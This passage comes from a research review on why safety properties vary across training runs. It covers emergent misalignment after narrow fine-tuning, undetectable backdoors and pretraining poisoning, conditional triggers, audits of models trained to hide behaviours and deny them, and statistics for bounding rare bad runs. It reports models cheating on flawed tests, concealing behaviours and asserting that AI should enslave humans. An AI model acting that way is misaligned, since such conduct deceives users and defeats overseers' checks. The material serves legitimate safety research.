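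Differences between runs were smaller in other fine-tuning experiments. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the share of harmful requests that succeeded had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points across three seeds. Under ordinary sequential fine-tuning, the share averaged 75.3% for one model and 41.0% for another, so the choice of model mattered far more than the seed.

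### Certified robustness

Safety properties can vary much more between training runs than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten reached at least 99.4% accuracy. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for a proof that changing each pixel by at most ε could not alter the classifier's label. Certified robustness is the percentage of images for which it found one.

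At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. If the networks were equally robust and each proof succeeded independently, testing 100 images would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This differs from Jordan's result for accuracy, where doing well on one half of the test set did not carry over to the other.

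The large spread depends partly on the choice of ε. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a small difference in how much change a network tolerates can greatly alter its score. If the networks' curves have similar shapes, differences of roughly 15% in the tolerated change would be enough to explain the spread. Le and Cao also allowed only five minutes for each proof, so some networks may have scored lower because they are harder to verify, even where no harmful change exists.

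In a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. The correlation between the two halves of the test set was as low as 0.31, so choosing the seed with the best certified score would be less reliable on this task.

### When misalignment is the usual result

Fine-tuning can also produce broader changes in behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws but no comment or explanation. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to coding were misaligned. For example, it gave illegal advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

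The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

OpenAI researchers found similar results with other data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. Every dataset of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while the corresponding correct advice did not. In these experiments, training on incorrect advice usually produced a misaligned model, though many of its individual answers could still be harmless.

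Open models were less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 of them on secure and insecure code, using two seeds for each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one on 240 prompts. Only two models met this test on both seeds, and they were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Three others met it on one seed.

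All three models with mixed results shifted in the same direction on both seeds, so the seed did not necessarily switch misalignment on or off. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, for example, the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse on one seed and 2.06 points worse on the other, on a ten-point scale. Only the larger difference was statistically significant.

Two seeds also give little information about how often misalignment occurs. If 60% of a model's fine-tuning runs produced misalignment, both seeds would show it only 36% of the time, and neither would show it 16% of the time. A model that shows no misalignment on two seeds could therefore still develop it fairly often.

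The training data had a much clearer effect. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models were significantly misaligned on the same prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the prompts' questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to computer code.

Whether a model learns the behaviour that leads to misalignment can also depend on chance. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. They gave it programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward by cheating. The model became more misaligned in unrelated situations in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others.

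The researchers then repeated the experiment after training the model on documents that described cheating as acceptable, hoping this would prevent broad misalignment. Instead, the model quickly learned to cheat in nearly every run, whereas without the documents it had done so in only some. The resulting models were also more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. With only four or five runs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a rare exception.

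### Why does narrow training have general effects?

A model could, in principle, learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. This often does not happen, and one explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one.

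Wang and colleagues provide a possible mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and found a feature associated with a "toxic persona". It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may strengthen a general pattern already in the model, which could require less change than learning to behave badly in only one field.

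In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, looking for a narrow alternative to the general solution. None produced similar or lower training loss along with clearly better behaviour on other questions. This supports the idea that the general solution is the usual outcome for that model and dataset. It does not rule out a narrow solution, since the schedules may all have led to the same part of the loss landscape.

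A model can learn a narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned. After eight training steps, the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task on both seeds, with no significant broad misalignment. By step 40, it was strongly misaligned. Whether misalignment is typical can therefore depend on when training stops.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping to limit misalignment, but Betley and colleagues are more doubtful. In their experiments on a model with 32 billion weights, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment had begun to rise, so stopping early would leave the model less skilled at the task.

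The general effect also weakens as test questions get further from the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance in the original model's internal activity and found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data but not its content, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by about half on average. The paper argues that these results fit ordinary generalisation from the data better than a complete change of persona.

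Other details of training matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of training responses largely explained why misalignment had seemed to disappear after only a few good examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another team's experiment in which training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. A result typical of one procedure may therefore be uncommon under another that looks almost the same.

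Models with similar overall misalignment rates can also misbehave in very different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. The paper compared models and datasets, so it does not show how much the mix of behaviours changes with the seed.

If general misalignment is easier to learn, a network that learned only the narrow task would be unusual, and a proof that nearly all runs behave alike would not be reassuring. This would not imply that most solutions are misaligned under the flat measure, because these experiments observed only the solutions that training reached.

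## Can a network look typical and still behave unusually?

A network can look typical and still behave unusually because most quantities that make it look typical are averages over inputs or weights. A behaviour that appears on very few inputs hardly changes an average over inputs, and the weights responsible for it may be too few to change an average over weights. Researchers have deliberately built such networks and, for some kinds of network, proved that no practical inspection can reveal the tampering.

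### Behaviour on very rare inputs

Suppose two networks give the same outputs except on a fraction ε of inputs, and the loss on any input lies between 0 and 1. Their average losses then differ by at most ε. If a theorem shows that nearly every training run ends with an average loss within 0.001 of some value, the networks from all of those runs could still misbehave on one input in 100 million.

Random testing has the same weakness. The probability that m independent tests all miss the behaviour is (1 − ε)^m, which is 99% for ε = 10^−8 and m = 10^6. At that ε, a developer would need about 300 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

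The loss used to train language models has no upper limit, but very rare errors still barely change the average. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 10^−20, its loss on that token is 46. If this happens on one token in 100 million, the average loss rises by less than 0.0000005, which is far less than the standard deviation of 0.0076 between seeds in the repeated training runs described earlier.

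These calculations assume that tests and real use draw inputs from the same distribution. If a once-rare topic becomes common, or if someone searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour, ε no longer measures the risk.

### When can a few weights matter?

If a network has 10^9 weights, each +1 or −1, reversing the signs of 10^5 of them lowers its overlap with the original network only from 1 to 0.9998. Its overlap with any other weight vector also changes by at most 0.0002, so the two networks are nearly indistinguishable in a theory written in terms of overlaps. Yet there are about 10^443,000 ways to choose which weights to reverse, and the resulting networks could behave in many different ways.

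Suppose the input entries to a perceptron of this size are also +1 or −1, and that we divide the weighted sum by √N to give it a standard deviation of 1 over random inputs. Reversing 10^5 weights chosen without regard to the input typically changes the sum by about 0.02 and changes the label of about 0.6% of random inputs. If we instead choose the weights to suit one particular input, reversing them can change its sum by 6.3, which is enough to reverse the label of practically any input.

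Reversing only 1,000 weights can't change any sum by more than 0.063. About 95% of random inputs have a sum further than this from zero, so their labels stay the same whichever 1,000 weights we reverse. In general, a small change to the weights can't change an input's label if the network's margin on that input is larger than the distance the weights move times the output's greatest sensitivity to them between the old and new values. This sensitivity depends on the input, so measuring it on ordinary inputs gives no guarantee for rare ones.

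How easily a deep network's behaviour can be changed depends on how the weights produce it, not just on the behaviour itself. If a hidden neuron outputs zero on all ordinary inputs, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on those inputs, but it may have a large effect on an input that activates the neuron. By contrast, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that every network has an equivalent with one extra layer and a similar number of weights whose behaviour stays the same if any single weight is changed. The equivalent network's gradient is zero for every loss function, so gradient descent does not change it.

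### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden condition that makes a network misbehave on certain inputs. In the main results of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone with a secret key can change the label the network gives any input by slightly altering that input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. Inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data, because otherwise an accuracy test would expose it.

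One of their theorems covers every training procedure, but it guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden only from inspectors who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Another theorem guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

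Undetectable here means that no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. An inspector with unlimited computing time might be able to, so backdoored networks can still be atypical under honest training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes this limit on the inspector for another class of networks. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input entries into m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The later layers can be deep, but they must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. The probability that the weights have any given property then differs between honest and tampered training by at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. For m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is 1 percentage point. A property of the weights that is unlikely under honest training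 is therefore almost equally unlikely under tampered training.

| Theorem | Networks covered | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, input-output access | any | outputs on chosen inputs | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | one hidden layer of random cosine features | all weights and training data | certain lattice problems are hard |
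| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | one hidden layer of random ReLU features | all weights and training data | the planted clique problem is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | all weights and unlimited computing time | none for undetectability |

Lattice problems concern short vectors in high-dimensional grids and are the basis of much modern cryptography. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

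The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues relies on typical-case theory. Each possible first layer defines a symmetric binary perceptron, and planting favours layers with more solutions, as in the planted model described earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that the number of solutions hardly varies between random layers when m is much smaller than n, so planting hardly changes the distribution of first layers.

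The backdoor gives the person who planted it pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks in this class also have such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. The unusual behaviour on rare inputs is therefore typical of these networks, and the backdoor only reveals where it occurs.

These results do not yet extend to ordinary deep networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the full-access theorem of 2022 requires weights from a known random distribution, which gives the inspector a definite standard to compare them against. Other researchers have extended the theory to arbitrary networks, including language models, but only with cryptographic tools that are still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) conjectures undetectability for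 modern networks and notes that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. A better typical-case theory of training could therefore help prove that some tampering is undetectable.

### Why existence does not imply discovery

Planting a backdoor shows that a network can look typical and still behave unusually, but not that ordinary training would produce such a network. The planted network comes from a different procedure, and its probability under ordinary training could be effectively zero. Results like that of Bogdanov and colleagues are the exception, because there the two procedures produce almost the same distribution.

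Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if no efficient algorithm can learn a secret condition from labelled examples, no efficient training procedure can install that condition in a network through the labels. If training on examples labelled according to the condition produces a network that recognises it in new inputs, the training procedure has learned the condition from those examples. The cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because their makers tamper with the random numbers or the weights.

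Kaneko tested the result on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and a defender's ability to reconstruct the secret condition rose together when the condition was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This theorem assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples of triggering inputs as the attacker used. Someone who does not know that a backdoor exists has no such examples, so the theorem does not provide a way to detect one. It also concerns only conditions that somebody specified. A network could still acquire an unintended condition from its initial weights or from accidental patterns in the data.

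### Conditional behaviour in language models

Developers can also train language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. Evan Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024, and compared the models' answers with and without the trigger to check that the behaviour was conditional. In more recent experiments, researchers have planted such behaviour earlier in training and tested whether it survives the later stages.

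*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted text in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then trained them in three further stages. On ordinary prompts, the models kept their full capabilities and showed no sign of the planted behaviour. On prompts with the trigger, the results varied greatly between seeds. In one set of tests, the largest models misbehaved between 3.9% and 26.0% of the time after the first stage of fine-tuning.

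The researchers also trained one model of each size without planted text, and these models never showed the behaviour, which is good evidence that the planted text caused it. But the researchers tested only for the planted behaviour, so they could not tell whether the clean models had other conditional faults.

The planted text can be a tiny part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of planted samples needed barely changes as the training dataset grows. If the dataset becomes ten times larger, their share can be about ten times smaller. In some of these experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, which is harmless and easy to measure.

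A model can also learn to misbehave only under certain conditions without anyone choosing those conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code that had caused emergent misalignment in earlier experiments. The models appeared almost normal on the usual test questions but showed misalignment when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

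| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, answers misaligned with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, answers misaligned with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. GPT-4o's rate was 22.3% on prompts with such a cue, but if one prompt in 1,000 contained it, those prompts would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

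These figures are averages over at least three seeds for each mixture. The models misbehaved mainly when the prompt contained a cue, so the failures come from rare inputs more than from rare networks, and training again with another seed is unlikely to remove them. Further fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful conversations did not reliably remove them either. Afterward, models could behave well on the standard questions but still be misaligned on prompts that resembled code.

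Averaged over all questions, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at three of the shares to confirm that this was not just noise.

This experiment is closer to ordinary training than a planted backdoor is, because nobody specified the trigger. But the researchers chose the flawed data and suspected which cues might matter, so the experiment does not show how often accidental flaws in a developer's data have similar effects.

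### How well do audits find hidden behaviour?

Current methods often detect hidden behaviour in language models, but they also miss much of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

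With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied text fragments for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers and were easy to identify. The tools helped much less with models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour than with models trained on documents describing it.

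These hidden behaviours required only a restricted change to the weights. The researchers used adapters of rank 64, so each change to a weight matrix combines 64 patterns. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, that leaves about one million adjustable numbers instead of 67 million.

An average can reveal planted behaviour if it measures something that the planting changes on every input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference in internal activity between a fine-tuned model and the original over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Across 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, this average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An investigating model with access to the average was more than twice as good at identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose as one that could only converse with the models.

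The bound on average loss does not prevent this, because it concerns outputs, and internal activity can change where the outputs stay the same. However, the method needs the original model for comparison, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal, though it sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to learn.

Many models deliberately trained to behave unusually also look atypical in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' conversational quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and a judge could often recognise their written reasoning. Retraining the models with a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, recovered much of what they had lost. Whether a planted behaviour is detected may therefore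 depend on side effects of the planting, and the result may not carry over to a behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

### Equal loss with different computation

Even without a rare trigger, two networks can have the same training loss and compute their answers differently. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that standard tests are therefore not enough to show that a widely used general system is safe. Training usually leaves the internal algorithm underspecified, as it did for the transformers that learned either to count parentheses or to check their nesting. Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through its data, so they control these algorithms only indirectly.

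Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that the simpler of two solutions can be preferred even if it fits slightly worse. They use singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Let Δℓ be the amount by which the simple solution's average loss exceeds the complex one's, and let Δλ be the difference in their complexity. With n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the region around the simple solution is approximately

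Δλ log n − nΔℓ.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity and is lower for solutions in broader basins of the loss landscape. Suppose a complex solution has a higher λ than a simple one (Δλ = 10) but a slightly lower loss (Δℓ = 0.001). The posterior favours the simple solution until there are about 117,000 examples, and then favours the complex one because it fits the data better.

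A rare fault might never add enough loss to reverse this preference. Suppose the simple solution has an extra loss of 1 on one input in 100 million, so that Δℓ = 10^−8. With a trillion examples, the fault contributes 10,000 to nΔℓ. If Δλ is 1,000, Δλ log n is about 27,600, so the posterior still strongly favours the faulty solution, and a network with the fault would be typical under the posterior.

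Whether this happens in practice depends on two assumptions. The first is that safe behaviour is more complex than the alternatives, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find plausible because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. They do not measure the complexity of either kind of solution in a large model. The second is that gradient descent tends to reach the kinds of solution that have high posterior probability. They cite an experiment on small transformers in which training approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, which is consistent with the theory. The simpler solution was the one that generalised, so simplicity is not always a disadvantage.

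Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider two objections. The first is that developers have made great progress without understanding how data shape a network's internal structure, and may continue to. They reply that engineers built early steam engines without thermodynamics, but needed the theory once the engines ran at extreme pressures. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand well enough. They accept that this is possible, but point to recent progress in finding interpretable structure inside large models.

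A difference in internal computation is not necessarily a safety problem. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, together with their weights, changes its description but not its output on any input. A useful description of internal structure would have to separate harmless differences like this from those that affect behaviour.

### Describing one network

Typical-case theories describe ensembles of networks, but an inspector usually has only one network. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient of a single trained network. But the estimate relies on the average loss at nearby weight settings, and leaving out one input in 100 million would change a bounded loss by only about 10^−8 at each setting. The estimate therefore contains almost no direct information about how the network behaves on such rare inputs.

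*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) adapts the replica approach to a single network. In the usual theory, the variables are the weights, and the overlap measures how similar two solutions are. Li keeps the trained weights fixed and replaces each neuron with a variable that can be +1 or −1. The weight between two neurons determines how strongly their variables tend to agree or disagree.

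A simulation then draws 1,000 configurations of these variables at a given temperature. The configurations are nearly random and overlap little at high temperature, and the weights restrict them more as the temperature falls. The descriptor is a curve that shows how the average size of the overlap between two configurations changes with temperature.

Li tested this mainly on networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The curves of trained networks clearly differed from those of random ones at low temperatures. In one experiment on distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, two checkpoints from the same training run had similar weight distributions, and both had a training loss of about 0.00015 and more than 99.9% test accuracy, but their curves were clearly different. The descriptor therefore detects changes that loss and accuracy do not show, although Li did not find that the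 later checkpoint generalised any better.

A second experiment is closer to a safety test. Li prepared a network to give a fixed response to a random pattern in its internal input, and rescaled the weights to resemble an ordinary random initialisation. Li then trained copies on photographs at two learning rates. Both reached similar loss and accuracy, but their curves differed. The copy trained at the lower rate was more vulnerable to the planted pattern, while the other was about as robust as a standard network.

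This result is encouraging but preliminary. In Li's other experiments, changing the learning rate alone could change the curve, so the planted pattern may not explain the whole difference. When Li planted a pattern in the images themselves, the method gave no similar signal, and the network did not become similarly vulnerable. Li also calls the conversion from neurons to two-valued variables naive and says the simulation requires too much computation for large models.

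Even for a single network, the curve is an average over hidden neurons. Each of the 768 neurons directly contributes only about 0.13% of an overlap, so a fault that depends on a few of them could be hard to see unless they strongly influence the others. An inspector would also need to know how often ordinary networks produce suspicious curves. Li measured the normal variation with ten networks. Even if a test raised no false alarms on ten ordinary networks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

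## How could the chance of a bad training run be bounded?

The simplest way to bound the chance of a bad training run is to repeat the training and count the failures. If a fraction p of runs produce a bad network, n independent runs all turn out well with probability (1 − p)^n. After n good runs, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value that makes this probability 5%.

| Independent runs, all good | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
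|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Chang and colleagues needed 745 GPU-hours for one pretraining run of a model with one billion weights, so 3,000 such runs would take 2.2 million GPU-hours. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a model with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much data would need about 7 million GPU-hours for one run and 22 billion for 3,000. Developers of large models usually train once, and one good run is consistent with almost any chance of a bad run.

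The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests recognise every bad network. Fifty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model share one pretraining run, so they sample pretraining only once. If the tests catch only half of bad networks, the bound for 50 runs doubles to 11.6%. If the tests can't detect the fault at all, as with some hidden triggers, no number of runs can bound the chance of a bad network.

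A procedure that fails 5.8% of the time produces 50 good runs out of 50 one time in 20, so no analysis of those 50 passes can guarantee a lower failure rate with 95% confidence. To guarantee a lower rate from 50 runs, we need more information from each run than a pass or a fail, or an assumption about how runs go wrong.

### Many copies of one model

Large numbers of users do not average out a bad training run, because they all share its result. Let P be the failure rate of a trained network, which varies from run to run. If m copies of one network fail independently once P is fixed, the share that fail has variance

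Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/m.

More copies shrink only the second term. Suppose 1% of runs produce a network that fails half its users, and the rest produce networks that never fail. If a million people use one network, there is a 99% chance that it fails none of them and a 1% chance that it fails about 500,000.

A company could instead train ten models independently and give each to a tenth of the users. The expected number of people affected is still 5,000, but the chance that at least one model is bad rises to 9.6%, and each bad model affects only about 50,000 people. This is an improvement if a few small failures are better than one large one. If one bad model could cause a catastrophe on its own, using ten makes a catastrophe nearly ten times as likely.

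### Choosing the best of several runs

If a developer trains several networks and releases the one that scores best, the released network is not a random draw from the distribution over training runs. Whether this selection makes a fault more or less likely depends on how the fault relates to the score. Suppose 1% of runs have a certain fault. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the chosen network has a 1% chance of being faulty, however many networks are trained. If faulty networks always score lowest, the best of ten is faulty only if all ten are, which has probability 10^−20. If they always score highest, perhaps because they have learned to cheat on the test, the best of ten is faulty 9.6% of the time and the best of 100 is faulty 63% of the time.

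Selecting one network from k candidates raises the probability of a fault by at most a factor of k, because the chosen network can be faulty only if at least one candidate is. If an ordinary run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, the best of ten runs has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

Selecting networks with a safety test helps only as much as the test separates good networks from bad ones. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, considers a case where 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass. In that case, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. If aligned models were 100 times as likely to pass, the chance would be about 50%.

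The post also distinguishes using a test to select models from training models on it. Someone looking for a French speaker could ask passers-by to translate a phrase until one succeeds, and that person would probably speak French. If they instead offered the first passer-by a million pounds to say a phrase in French, the passer-by would probably look it up. Similarly, training a model on a test can teach it to pass without making it any safer.

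### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If a draw x has probability p(x) under the ordinary distribution and q(x) under the altered one, a failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and a success counts as 0. The average over many draws estimates the ordinary failure rate.

For a training run, x would be the initial weights and the order of the data. The training code generates both from known distributions, so the ratio p(x)/q(x) is easy to calculate. The only other requirement is a test of whether the finished network is bad. It is hard to find an altered distribution that makes bad runs common without making the ratios very unequal. Suppose we shift the mean of each of a network's million initial weights by 1% of its standard deviation. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard deviation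 of 10, so ratios commonly differ by factors of tens of thousands, and a few draws dominate the estimate. A useful alteration would have to affect only a few directions that matter. These may be hard to find, since Jordan's and Kwok and colleagues' experiments showed that tiny early changes can redirect a whole run.

*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a poor choice of altered distribution can be worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose a run can fail in two ways, A and B, each with probability one in a million, and the altered distribution makes A happen half the time but makes B a million times rarer. A thousand draws will almost certainly give a stable estimate of about one in a million, which is half the true rate. If B does appear, it receives a weight of one million. The variance of the estimate is therefore about 500,000 times that of ordinary sampling, but a typical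 set of results would not reveal the problem.

Scherlis and Belrose used importance sampling over network weights to measure local volumes, but no published study seems to have used it to estimate how often training produces a given behaviour.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. It requires a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. If L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K are increasing levels of the score and L_K means failure, then

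P(failure) = P(score reaches L_1) × P(reaches L_2, given L_1) × … × P(reaches L_K, given L_(K−1)).

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to simulated driving. At each stage, the procedure discards the simulations that have not come within a threshold of a violation. It replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, cut off at the moment the survivor first crossed that threshold, and simulates the rest of the journey again. A corresponding procedure for training would save checkpoints, copy the most worrying runs and continue each copy with a different data order.

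Suppose one run in a million fails, and a failing run passes through six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. Splitting with 1,000 runs per stage would take 1,000 full runs and 900 restarts at each of the five later stages. Under ideal conditions, these 5,500 full and partial runs would give a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary repetition would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision. Splitting could make very rare faults measurable in small networks, but 5,500 runs is far too many for a large language model.

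The score must be measurable at checkpoints, before the fault is fully developed. *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (2022) calls such a score a reaction coordinate and notes that the method also depends on the amount of noise, because the copies have to diverge. Both requirements are hard to meet in deep networks. If chance events in the first 100 steps decide the outcome but the score reveals it only at step 10,000, every copy made then will have the same outcome. The weight statistics that began to deviate early in van der Wal and colleagues' two outlier runs are one possible score, though they would indicate instability and not, for example, a hidden tendency to deceive.

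Researchers have applied splitting to trained networks but apparently not to training runs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used it to estimate how often random changes to an image would make a fixed classifier fail.

### Tilting the distribution of training runs

Tilting multiplies the probability of each run by exp(sA), where A is a quantity measured on the run and s sets the strength of the bias. A similar weighting revealed dense regions of perceptron solutions, but tilting applies to whole training trajectories.

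Suppose A follows a standard Gaussian over training runs, and a run is bad if A exceeds 5, which happens in about three runs in ten million. Tilting with s = 5 moves the mean of A to 5, so half of the tilted runs are bad. After correcting for the tilt, we can estimate the original probability from 1,000 tilted runs with a relative standard error of about 7.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million runs for the same precision. This calculation assumes that we can draw tilted runs as easily as ordinary ones and that we know the tilted distribution's normalising constant, which we would have to estimate in practice.

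*Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (Mair, Rose and Garrahan, 2022) applied tilting to trajectories of network weights. The method starts from a random walk in weight space, which does no learning, and favours paths whose total loss is low. The algorithm repeatedly replaces part of a path with a new random piece. It always accepts the change if the total loss falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−s × increase in loss), where s sets the strength of the bias. On 2,048 images of handwritten digits, paths of 32 small convolutional networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy at the strongest bias tested.

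They aimed to train ensembles of good networks. *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (2023) adapts the same approach to training on small batches. To estimate the chance of a bad run instead, we would have to replace the random walk with the training procedure and the loss with a measure of bad behaviour. Mair and colleagues' most efficient moves change one point of a path while keeping its neighbours fixed. This is easy for a random walk, but changing one step of gradient descent usually changes every later step. They also report that the acceptance rate generally falls exponentially with the size of the network, a problem they did not solve.

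Theory could replace some of this sampling. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) shows that training is exponentially unlikely to stray from paths with low action. A path's action measures how improbable the gradient noise would have to be for training to follow it. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses this measure to find the likely sequences of moves between regions of the loss landscape. According to the 2022 study of non-equilibrium trajectories, minimising the action is more reliable than splitting when the noise is very small and the action is known. Doing this for a large network would require describing the gradient noise throughout weight space and searching an enormous number of paths.

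### Rare outputs of one trained model

Research on low-probability estimation has progressed much further, but it concerns models that have already been trained. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined the problem as estimating how often inputs from a specified distribution make a given model produce a certain kind of output, when such outputs are too rare to observe by random sampling.

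The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction, which had a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The true probabilities were measured with 2^32 (about four billion) random inputs, but each estimation method was allowed only 2^16 (about 65,000) runs of the model.

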